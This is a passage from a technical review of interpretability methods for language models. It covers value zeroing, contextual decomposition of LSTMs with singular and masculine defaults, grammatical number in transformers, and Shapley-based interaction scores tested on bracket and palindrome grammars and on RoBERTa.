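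Value zeroing gives scores close to the norm-based scores for attention alone because, in this layer, removing token j changes the output by exactly its weighted value vector. With Euclidean distance, value zeroing would reproduce the norm-based scores. In a real layer, the two sets of scores can differ much more, because normalisation and the feed-forward network transform the output before value zeroing measures the change. The choice of distance seems to matter less. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated one of their tests on BERT with Euclidean and rank-based distances and found the same pattern.

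The last column of the table reflects a disagreement about the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from their low mixing ratio that BERT's layers mostly preserve each token's vector. Mohebbi and colleagues reply that the preserved vector already contains context from earlier layers, so a large residual doesn't mean that a token has stayed free of context. This is a fair point about the model as a whole, but the mixing ratio still describes how much a single layer adds. The normalised value-zeroing scores show only where that new information came from. If the target's old vector in the example were (10, 10), the two distances would fall to about 0.0006 and 0.0004, but the normalised scores would still be 0.57 and 0.43.

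### Do the scores find the cue word?

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ slightly, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. They chose five sets about number agreement, on which language models do well. In "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", the model has to prefer "do" to "does", and the cue word is "pictures". In "Jeffrey has not passed [mask] museums", it has to prefer "these" to "this", and the cue word is "museums". The sets contain 4,276 examples. They fine-tuned a second version of each model on half of the examples and tested both versions on the other half.

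If a model gets these sentences right, its representation of the mask should depend heavily on the cue word. Mohebbi and colleagues measured this in each layer by the cue word's share of the total score and by its rank. Value zeroing gave the cue word more weight than the other context-mixing methods did in every layer of BERT, and it also did best on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another encoder. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Norm-based analysis of attention alone did clearly better, but adding the residual connection and the first normalisation made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue.

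Like other tests with cue words, this one mainly measures plausibility. A method that favoured the cue word in every layer would do well on it even if half the layers moved no information about number.

### Comparison with probes

To find out which layers contain the information, Mohebbi and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal vectors. The probes predicted from the mask's vector in each layer whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural. They were scored by compression, which is 1 for random guessing and rises as the labels become easier to predict. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value zeroing also gave the cue word more weight at these two layers.

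They then calculated the rank correlation across layers between compression and the cue word's share of the score. The table shows these correlations and the results of the blank-out test that followed.

| Method | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
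| Norm-based, with residual and first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input | −0.96 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation with probing in both versions of the model. But BERT has only twelve layers, so each correlation is based on about a dozen data points, and the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how high the correlation should be. Compression depends on everything the mask's vector has accumulated up to a given layer, whereas value zeroing measures what that layer contributes. A layer that adds nothing about grammatical number can still have high compression, because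 the residual connection carries the information forward.

The strongly negative correlations for gradients call for similar caution. Compression rises steadily from the first layer to the last, and the gradient scores for the cue word fall steadily, so a correlation near −1 is almost inevitable. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. That is right if the aim is to measure context mixing, but a gradient taken at layer 9 measures how much the vector at the cue word's position still affects the output. Once the information that "pictures" is plural has reached the mask, changing the vector at "pictures" should make little difference. The falling scores may therefore be a correct measure of that vector's shrinking effect on the output.

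### Comparison with blank-out

Mohebbi and colleagues used the blank-out test to check faithfulness. They calculated the probabilities over only the correct word and its alternative, and compared the blank-out scores with each method's scores for the whole model. The gradient-based methods produce whole-model scores directly. For the other methods, they combined the layers' scores using rollout.

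Value zeroing again had the highest correlations, but they were modest, at 0.26 for the pre-trained model and 0.31 for the fine-tuned one. DeepLIFT reached 0.20 and 0.29. Mohebbi and colleagues give no margins of error, so a lead of only 0.02 on the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that value zeroing is the more faithful method. The evidence that value zeroing improves on the other context-mixing scores is clearer, although norm-based analysis of attention alone comes fairly close on the pre-trained model.

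Some of the figures conflict with earlier results. Rollout of attention weights correlated with blank-out at 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer agreement model, but at −0.10 in pre-trained BERT on a similar task. GlobEnc's scores correlated with gradient × input at 0.72 to 0.78 on three classification datasets, but here they are unrelated to blank-out. A high correlation for one model, task and standard of comparison therefore does not reliably predict a high correlation for another.

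The design of the test may partly explain the low correlations. In "The pictures of some hat [mask] scaring Marcus", replacing the cue word "pictures" lowered the fine-tuned model's probability of "were" by 0.99. When one word matters so much, most of the others hardly affect the prediction, so their order in the blank-out ranking is partly noise. Rank correlation counts their order as much as the position of the cue word. On this sentence, value zeroing gave its highest score to "pictures", the gradient-based methods tended to highlight the attractor "hat", and the attention-based scores tended to be high for the CLS token.

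Blank-out also changes the attention weights, which value zeroing deliberately holds fixed. When removing a word makes the model attend elsewhere, that shift is part of the word's effect on the output, and blank-out is right to include it. The two methods would therefore disagree even if both measured exactly what they should. Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that no such evaluation can be definitive, because there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model.

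### Limits of the method

Value zeroing can understate the contribution of redundant words even though it holds attention fixed. Suppose the target's old vector is (1, 0), and two tokens with the same value vector, (0, 5), each have an attention weight of 0.5. The output is (1, 5). Zeroing either token gives (1, 2.5), at a cosine distance of only 0.017, because the other token still moves the output in the same direction. Zeroing both gives (1, 0), at a distance of 0.80. Removing one token at a time misses this feature interaction almost entirely, so a third token with a modest effect could outrank both.

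Another difficulty is the choice of zero as the replacement. The zero vector serves as a baseline, as in integrated gradients, but a trained model may never produce a value vector of zeros for a real token. Zeroing a token's value vector also removes whatever all tokens' value vectors have in common. If two tokens had identical value vectors, swapping them would change nothing, but zeroing either one would usually change the output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) suggests that the choice of replacement matters, though it scores internal representations and weights, not input tokens. In that paper, gradient-based methods that did well under activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input, did much less well when the replacement was zero.

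Value zeroing is also slow. For a text of n tokens and a model with L layers, a full set of scores takes n × L extra layer computations, each covering all n positions. Doubling the length of the text therefore at least quadruples the computation. Norm-based methods can calculate their scores from a single run of the model, and Modarressi and colleagues computed all the attention-based maps in their comparison for 256 short film reviews in five seconds. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls value zeroing computationally heavy because it needs so many forward passes. It can still be fast enough to use, since *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) included it while ruling out many other perturbation methods as too slow for its datasets.

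The 2023 tests covered only encoders and short English sentences that test number agreement. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended value zeroing and norm-based analysis to speech models, including some encoder-decoder models. Researchers have since applied value zeroing to translation models and to decoders such as Llama and Mistral, where gradient-based attribution compares more favorably with it.

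Value zeroing describes one layer at a time and depends on rollout for a score across the whole model. Rollout multiplies its inputs as if they were shares of information, but the cosine distances from value zeroing are not shares. Rollout also depends on how much of each vector the residual connection preserves, which value zeroing doesn't measure. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 with blank-out are for the two methods combined, so they cannot show whether value zeroing or rollout causes the remaining disagreement.

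## What did contextual decomposition show about number and gender in language models?

Contextual decomposition follows a word's contribution through the whole network to the score of every possible next word, so it needs no rollout. It can also measure how much of each score comes from constants inside the model rather than from words in the text. Researchers in Amsterdam used it to find out where a language model gets the number of a verb and the gender of a pronoun.

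Their model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward two vectors, a memory c and a state h. At each word it computes a candidate c̃ for new memory content and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much old memory to keep, the input gate i how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate o how much of the memory to pass on:

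cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The products multiply the vectors number by number. Each gate is a non-linear function of a sum, for example fₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the current word's vector, W and V are trained matrices and b is a trained constant. Such constants are usually called biases, but here they are called intercepts to avoid confusion with bias in the ordinary sense. A decoder scores the possible next words by multiplying hₜ by a matrix and adding another intercept for each word in the vocabulary.

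### Splitting every state in two

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. The user chooses a phrase, which can be a single word, and the method splits every state into two parts, h = β + γ, where β is due to the phrase and γ to everything else. Multiplying the last β by the decoder's matrix gives the phrase's contribution to each output word's score.

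The two parts are hard to keep separate when they pass through a non-linear function such as tanh. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the inputs could be added, as the Shapley value does. For example, if the inputs are 2 and −1, the output is tanh(2 − 1) = 0.762.

- The input 2 adds tanh(2) − tanh(0) = 0.964 if it comes first and tanh(1) − tanh(−1) = 1.523 if it comes second. Its share is the average, 1.244.
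- The input −1 adds −0.762 if it comes first and tanh(1) − tanh(2) = −0.202 if it comes second. Its share is −0.482.

The shares sum to 0.762. Each function in the LSTM has at most four inputs, so at most 24 orders need averaging. This takes far less computation than a Shapley calculation over all the words of a sentence, but chaining these small calculations does not give the Shapley value of the whole network. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore describes the decomposition as only an approximation of a word's impact.

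The shares also depend on the surrounding words. In the example, the input 2 receives 1.244 next to −1 but would receive 0.964 alone. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) treats this dependence as a flaw and proposes averaging a phrase's score over many sampled contexts.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on sentiment classifiers. They took film reviews containing a long phrase with the opposite sentiment to the review overall, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, leaving words out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. People labelled the phrases, so this is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

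### Which interactions belong to the phrase?

An LSTM multiplies its gates by its memory, which mixes the parts of one with the parts of the other. The forget gate has three parts (phrase, other words, intercept) and the old memory has two, which gives six products. The input gate and the candidate have three parts each, which gives nine more. Researchers have to decide which of these 15 products count toward the phrase's contribution.

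Murdoch and colleagues count five of these products, those that combine the phrase with itself or with an intercept. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) let researchers choose which products to count, and called the result generalised contextual decomposition. They point out that in "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when that information should be used. If other words open a gate and let through content that came from "boys", the original rule no longer attributes that content to "boys". Jumelet and colleagues therefore count phrase content as inside even when other words control the gate, but not other words' content when the phrase controls the gate. They also include the product of two intercepts, but only while the model is reading the phrase.

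The table applies the rules to an invented example with a forget gate of 0.8 and a memory value of 2. The phrase supplies 0.3 of the gate's 0.8 and 1.5 of the memory's 2.

| Part of the gate | Part of the memory | Product | Murdoch and colleagues | Jumelet and colleagues | Without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phrase, 0.3 | phrase, 1.5 | 0.45 | inside | inside | inside |
| intercept, 0.1 | phrase, 1.5 | 0.15 | inside | inside | outside |
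| other words, 0.4 | phrase, 1.5 | 0.60 | outside | inside | inside |
| whole gate, 0.8 | other words, 0.5 | 0.40 | outside | outside | outside |
| **Phrase's total** | | | **0.60** | **1.20** | **1.05** |

So the same phrase can receive 0.60 or 1.20 for the same step, depending on the rule. Jumelet and colleagues use the set of interactions in the last column to see what a phrase contributes without the gates' intercepts.

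Another of their sets isolates the model's own bias. It counts every word as outside, and the inside part begins with the intercepts and the model's state before the sentence. Whatever reaches the output from these is a preference that no word supplied, although the words still influence the gates it passes through.

### Singular and plural verbs

Jumelet and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia text by Gulordava and colleagues, and reported similar results for a second LSTM. The test sentences had a noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The boys near the car greet". For each sentence, they checked whether the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one, first in the full model and then using only one part of the decomposition. The table gives the percentage of sentences where the correct form scored higher.

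| Subject, intervening noun | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without gate intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The intercepts favour the singular verb almost regardless of the sentence, so they are nearly always right when the subject is singular and nearly always wrong when it is plural. A plural subject's contribution alone always makes the plural verb score higher. When both nouns are singular, the subject's contribution alone predicts the correct verb less often than the full model does. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the weights already contain a preference for the singular and the model predicts a plural verb only when the words provide enough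 evidence for it.

Their heat maps show the same asymmetry. On average, most of a plural verb's score came from the plural subject, while part of a singular verb's score also came from words that have no number. The maps show contributions as fractions of the verb's total score. This is a weak measure because adding 10 to the score of every word in the vocabulary would change the fractions but not the probabilities. The table avoids this problem because it compares two verb forms.

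The model defaults to the singular, even though plural verb forms occurred over five times as often as singular ones in the training text. (An English plural form such as "greet" is also the infinitive, so if word forms were counted, the figure does not show that plural subjects were more common.) The decoder's intercepts reflect this frequency and are higher on average for plural verbs, which works against the singular default. In short sentences such as "The boy greets", the subject alone put the singular verb ahead in 73.3 per cent of cases, and in 91.3 per cent once Jumelet and colleagues left out the intercepts.

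### "He" and "she"

For gender, the researchers used sentence templates such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she" from WinoBias, a collection made for testing gender bias. They created 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subject and object. One version used nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other used job titles that people associate with one gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the full model scored "he" above "she".

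| Subject, object | Gendered nouns | Job titles |
|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 |
| male, female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| female, male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| female, female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

Here too the intercepts contain a default, "he", which scored higher than "she" in every sentence when only the intercepts' contribution was counted. The decoder's intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Since the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, that gap alone multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3. In this case the default is also the more common word, as "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

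A female noun's contribution has to outweigh that advantage. When both nouns were female, the full model chose "he" in only 1.2 per cent of sentences, but "he" was still ahead in 77.2 per cent when only the subject's contribution was counted, and in 88.8 per cent when only the object's was. Without the decoder's intercept, those last two figures fall to 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, so each noun's contribution does strongly favour "she".

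The model had in effect learned the gender stereotype for male job titles but not for female ones. Even without the decoder's intercept, the contribution of a stereotypically female title such as "nurse" favoured "he" in 76 to 84 per cent of sentences. Stereotypically male titles favoured "he" even more strongly than nouns such as "father" did.

Jumelet and colleagues also conclude that the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, because male nouns contribute to "he" and female nouns to "she". This evidence isn't enough to show that, because a model that had only learned that "woman" makes "she" more likely later in a text would give the same result, and either pronoun is correct in these sentences.

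### How much depends on the treatment of intercepts?

Murdoch and colleagues found that their results improved when they put the intercept first in every order instead of averaging over all orders. In the tanh example, if −1 were an intercept, putting it first would change its share from −0.482 to −0.762, and the other input's share from 1.244 to 1.523. The intercept's share would stay at −0.762 however large the other input was. Jumelet and colleagues argue that this gives intercepts too much weight and that an unbiased method should use all orders.

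They noticed the effect of this choice only after peer review. They then recalculated everything, published both sets of figures, and stated that the numbers had changed but the qualitative conclusions had not. The table compares the percentages correct for sentences with an intervening noun.

| Subject, intervening noun | Intercepts only: fixed first | Intercepts only: all orders | Subject without gate intercepts: fixed first | Subject without gate intercepts: all orders |
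|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 100 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 100 | 98.8 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 0.5 | 7.0 | 81.0 | 99.8 |

The intercepts favour the singular under both treatments, so the main finding holds up well. But Jumelet and colleagues also write that without the intercepts the model strongly prefers plural verbs. That was true of the old figures, where a singular subject put the singular verb ahead only about one time in seven. In the new figures it does so in most sentences, and in 83.5 to 88.7 per cent when the decoder's intercepts are also left out. Singular nouns therefore carry information that the subject is singular. Plural verbs depend more on their subjects than singular verbs do, but the difference is smaller than the original account suggested.

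Both sets of figures come from decomposing a normal run of the model. Jumelet and colleagues did not run it with the intercepts removed, which might have changed the gates and everything that depends on them. They describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, but establishing that would require changing the model's internal state and checking whether the verb changes.

### Adding attention

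In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) extended the generalised method to a network with attention, the SHA-RNN, which combines LSTMs with a single attention head and is not a transformer. They trained it and an ordinary LSTM on English and Dutch Wikipedia text, and checked whether the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one.

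In the English SHA-RNN, it did so in 89 to 100 per cent of sentences with singular subjects, depending on the sentence type, but in only 2 to 16 per cent of those with plural subjects. Yet the network itself chose the right verb for plural subjects in 66 to 99 per cent of cases. The pattern was milder in the Dutch version, at 21 to 66 per cent for plural subjects.

Kersten and colleagues compare this with default reasoning, but note that the network's accuracy shows no preference for the singular, and leave the cause open. Accuracy can't settle whether the network reasons by default, because the 2019 LSTM was also about as accurate on plurals as on singulars. A more serious mismatch is that a plural subject usually contributed more to the singular verb in the SHA-RNN. If plural verbs need evidence from the words, the subject should contribute strongly to the plural verb, as it did in at least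 98 per cent of sentences in the 2019 LSTM. Even Kersten and colleagues' English LSTM, which was the same size as the 2019 model, gave the expected result for only 13 to 91 per cent of plural sentences, depending on the sentence type.

The new rules may be partly responsible. Kersten and colleagues apply layer normalisation to the phrase's part β by itself. If the trained scale is 1, a β of (0.01, −0.01) and a β of (10, −10) both become (1, −1), so a negligible contribution comes out as large as a dominant one. They treat softmax similarly, so if a phrase contributes nothing to the attention scores, its β is a row of zeros, which softmax turns into equal attention to every position. Kersten and colleagues conclude that the method works for attention models, but these results give little reason to trust its scores there. Other researchers have since adapted contextual decomposition to transformers,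 mainly to find circuits.

### Default reasoning in transformers

Early results for transformers seemed to show a plural default instead. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, divided the probability GPT-2 gave to the correct verb form by the probability it gave to the wrong one. This ratio was always higher for plural subjects, whatever came between subject and verb. They suggest that plural might be GPT-2's default, "as was found for LSTM LMs" by Jumelet and colleagues, but that earlier study had found a singular default.

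The two results need not conflict. A general preference for the more frequent verb forms would raise GPT-2's ratio for every plural subject and lower it for every singular one. The LSTM's decoder had such a preference. When the two nouns differed in number, the LSTM was also more accurate with plural subjects (92.0 per cent against 87.2), even though its gates favoured the singular. So output probabilities alone can't show which category is the default inside a model.

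Interventions are more informative. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) found directions in BERT's internal vectors that separate singular from plural, and reflected the vectors to the opposite side. BERT conjugated 91 per cent of verbs correctly before this change and up to 85 per cent incorrectly after it. The method assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so its success suggests that BERT represents both rather than marking only plurals.

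Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) tested for a default most directly, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a short list of active features, on three decoders: Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Among the features of the input words that affected the verb, many were active on plural nouns and only one, in Llama, was active on singular nouns. In Pythia, one output feature favours singular verbs by default, and plural nouns suppress it, which is close to what Jumelet and colleagues described in the LSTM.

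The shortage of singular features is weaker evidence than it seems, because these autoencoders discourage negative values and may represent only one side of a two-sided contrast. Solinsky and Pakhomov also used activation patching. They replaced a plural feature's value on the subject with its value in the matching singular sentence, or the reverse, and measured how much of the difference in verb preference this produced. The table shows the strongest feature in each model for sentences such as "The man in the park".

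| Model | Plural feature lowered to its singular value | Plural feature raised to its plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In Pythia and Gemma, it was easier to make a plural subject behave like a singular one than the reverse, as one would expect if the models treat a subject as singular unless something marks it as plural. In Llama, the largest of the three, the opposite was true. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models treat singular as the default, although the patching results support this only for Pythia and Gemma. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from human language, where plural is often the marked form.

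Later evidence on gender comes mainly from what translation models write rather than how they compute it. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) tested encoder-decoder translation models on sentences where a word such as "she" reveals a person's gender. With stereotypically male professions, the models often kept the masculine form despite a feminine cue, but the reverse did not happen. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested decoder models on sentences with no gender cue. Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine form about 85 per cent of the time. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow instructions, used feminine forms in about 25 per cent of cases, so further training can weaken the masculine default.

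## Can interactions between words reveal the grammar a model has learned?

A list with one score per token cannot show which tokens belong together. Suppose a model outputs 1 for correctly nested brackets and 0 for anything else. In both `( [ ] )` and `( ) [ ]`, blanking out any single bracket lowers the output from 1 to 0, so blank-out gives every bracket the same score. Yet the first bracket pairs with the last one in `( [ ] )` and with its neighbour in `( ) [ ]`.

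*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem for words with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-token methods give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, although the words are positive only in combination. The pronoun scores from contextual decomposition had the same limitation.

### Measuring the interaction of a pair

In the earlier two-token example, with outputs of 0 for neither token, 1 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 5 for both, the feature interaction was 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. In a longer text, the interaction of tokens i and j can depend on which other tokens are present. If T is a set of other tokens and v is the model's output for the tokens listed, then

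Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T)

A positive value means that the tokens do more together than separately, and a negative value usually means that they are redundant. To get one score per pair, we have to average over the possible sets T. The Shapley interaction index gives every size of T the same total weight. With n tokens in the text and t tokens in T, it is

SIIᵢⱼ = Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) · t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!

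Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed an alternative in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). It averages over all orders in which the tokens could be added, and T contains the tokens that come before both i and j. When pairs are the largest groups considered, this gives

STIIᵢⱼ = (2/n) · Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1.

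In the two-token example T can only be empty, so both indices give the pair a score of 2, but they score the single tokens differently. The Shapley interaction index keeps the Shapley values of 2 and 3, so its scores add up to 7. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the single tokens only their separate effects, 1 and 2, so its scores add up to 5, the model's output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) lists this as the main difference between the two indices' axioms.

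Pair scores also include interactions among larger groups of tokens. For example, if the output is 6 when three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise, no pair changes the output without the third token. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a score of 3, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 2.

### Models trained on known grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared seven interaction methods. Four of them remove tokens.

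| Method | Score for tokens i and j | Two-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | output for the full text, minus output without i and j | 5 |
| Archipelago | output with only i and j, minus output with no tokens | 5 |
| Shapley interaction index | average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over the sizes of T | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over orders of all tokens | 2 |

Archipelago first sorts tokens into groups that seem to interact and then scores each group, so the score of 5 applies only if it has grouped the two tokens. Group ablation and Archipelago measure a joint effect rather than an interaction in the strict sense. If the tokens' effects added up, so that the output with both was 3, these methods would give 3 and the two indices would give 0.

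The other three methods use second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one token changes when another token's vector changes. The Hessian method squares this derivative, and Hessian × input multiplies it by the input vectors. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients, then applies it again to the result, to avoid saturation.

To find out which methods are faithful, Jumelet and Zuidema needed models whose reasoning they could predict. They generated strings from probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules with a probability for each rule, and corrupted strings with a minimal change. They trained small networks to tell the well-formed strings from the corrupted ones until the networks got every training and test string right. They call such a network a grey box, because the task restricts what the network can rely on even though nobody has traced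 its computation. The published scores are for a one-layer LSTM with 20 units, and transformers gave similar results.

There were three languages:

- **Identity rule.** The first two symbols match and the rest are random, as in *aabcb*. Corruption changes one of the first two, giving *cabcb*.
- **Brackets.** Strings of up to 20 brackets of two types, nested at most four deep. Corruption turns one bracket into any other.
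- **Palindromes.** The second half mirrors the first in a separate set of symbols, as in *abBA*.

In each language, the grammar determines which pairs of tokens depend on each other. For every token in such a pair, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all other tokens and recorded its partner's position, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). Their metric, the average relative rank, is the mean of these positions over all tokens. Random interaction scores give about 0.5.

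### Which methods found the pairs?

For the identity rule, no method scored perfectly when zero vectors replaced the absent tokens. The Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored highest at 0.93, followed by the Shapley-Taylor index at 0.83. When the replacements came from other well-formed strings, group ablation, integrated Hessians and both Shapley indices reached 1.00, while Archipelago scored 0.24. With replacements from corrupted strings, Archipelago rose to 1.00 and integrated Hessians fell to 0.31.

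Archipelago's reversal occurs because the method inserts a pair of tokens into a replacement string and measures whether the output changes. If that string already obeys the rule, inserting two matching symbols at the start does not change the output.

The table shows the results for brackets. "Swapped type" replaces each bracket with its counterpart of the other type. "Well-formed strings" averages the scores over many complete replacement strings. In the last two columns, the missing brackets come from the training data, either from any string or only from strings that match the remaining brackets.

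| Method | Zero vector | Swapped type | Well-formed strings | Drawn freely | Drawn to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |

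The Hessian scored 0.413 and Hessian × input 0.542, so neither was much use. For palindromes, zero vectors again gave results close to chance (0.45 to 0.47 for group ablation and the two Shapley indices). Replacing each symbol with a fixed alternative, which had worked perfectly for brackets, raised those three methods' scores to between 0.92 and 0.98. Using well-formed strings instead raised them to 0.999 or 1.000.

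### Why the replacement matters so much

The baseline can create or destroy the evidence, as the string `( [ ] )` shows. Suppose the baseline swaps a bracket's type. Swapping only the first bracket gives `[ [ ] )`, which is ill-formed. Swapping the first and last gives `[ [ ] ]`, which is well-formed, but swapping the first and second gives `[ ( ] )`, which is not. For an ideal model that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others, the Shapley interaction index is then 4/3 for each matching pair and 1/3 for every other pair.

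Now suppose the replacement is a symbol the model never accepts. Only the intact string gets an output of 1, and all six pairs have an index of 1/3. The model still matches brackets perfectly, but the scores no longer show which brackets match. A zero vector may have a similar effect in the trained LSTM, which has never seen one in place of a bracket.

In the same example, a matching pair of brackets should score 0 under the printed formula for group ablation, because swapping both brackets leaves the string well-formed, and other pairs should score higher. But group ablation got a perfect result, which seems to make sense only if the ranking treated the smallest fall in output as the strongest interaction.

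### Does a perfect model use the grammar's rules?

A model could classify every string in the bracket task correctly by counting each type of bracket, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that perfect performance on these tasks requires relying on the grammar's rules. A well-formed string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type, and changing one bracket to corrupt it always upsets that balance. Because counting ignores order, the model would also accept `( [ ) ]`, but the corrupted strings never include such a case.

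The interaction scores are better evidence than the accuracy, because computing them means running the model on many strings outside the test set. In `( ) ( )`, changing the type of the first and second brackets gives `[ ] ( )`, and changing the type of the first and fourth gives `[ ) ( ]`. A counting model would accept both, so its interaction scores would not be expected to rank the true partner first. Group ablation and the Shapley interaction index always ranked the true partner first when brackets changed type, which makes pure counting very unlikely.

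This largely justifies the comparison of methods. If some methods recover all the pairs from a model, the model must respond to those pairs, so a method that scores 0.5 on the same model has missed some that the model responds to. However, the strings were short and had little nesting, so the results don't show that the LSTM would follow the rule for deeper nesting. Scores based only on outputs also can't distinguish a general rule from a memorised list. For the identity rule, a model that had memorised *aa*, *bb* and *cc* would get the same scores as one that compared the symbols.

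### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, using a collection called CoLA. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.70 with the correct labels. Because nobody knows what grammar such a model uses, they compared the interactions with a dependency parse, in which software links each word to the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, it would link "sugar" to "mixed". They again measured the average relative rank, this time of each word's interaction with the word it depends on.

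| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Words drawn singly | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Many of these scores are well above chance, so the interactions align with syntax to some extent. But zero vectors, which were among the worst baselines for brackets and palindromes, gave both Shapley indices their best results here. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a zero vector is a more neutral input for RoBERTa. That may be true, but the only evidence is that the resulting interactions agree better with the parse, which is a test of plausibility. If we choose the baseline that best reproduces the expected grammar, we can no longer use the result as evidence that the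 model has learned that grammar.

A method that is faithful on a small artificial task may not be faithful on a large language model, which they call the attribution generalisation problem. The scores for English could be low because the methods fail or because RoBERTa makes less use of these dependencies than expected, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Alignment with syntax also correlated only weakly (0.14) with how acceptable the model judged a sentence to be.

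Distance between words could also explain scores above 0.5, since words often depend on a near neighbour and a method that ranked nearby words highest might score that well. Jumelet and Zuidema do not report a comparison with such a ranking. They found that alignment was lower in longer sentences (a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation with padding tokens) and attribute this to the larger number of competing words. But the measure already adjusts for sentence length, so random scores would average about 0.5 at any length. The alignment itself may therefore be weaker in longer sentences.

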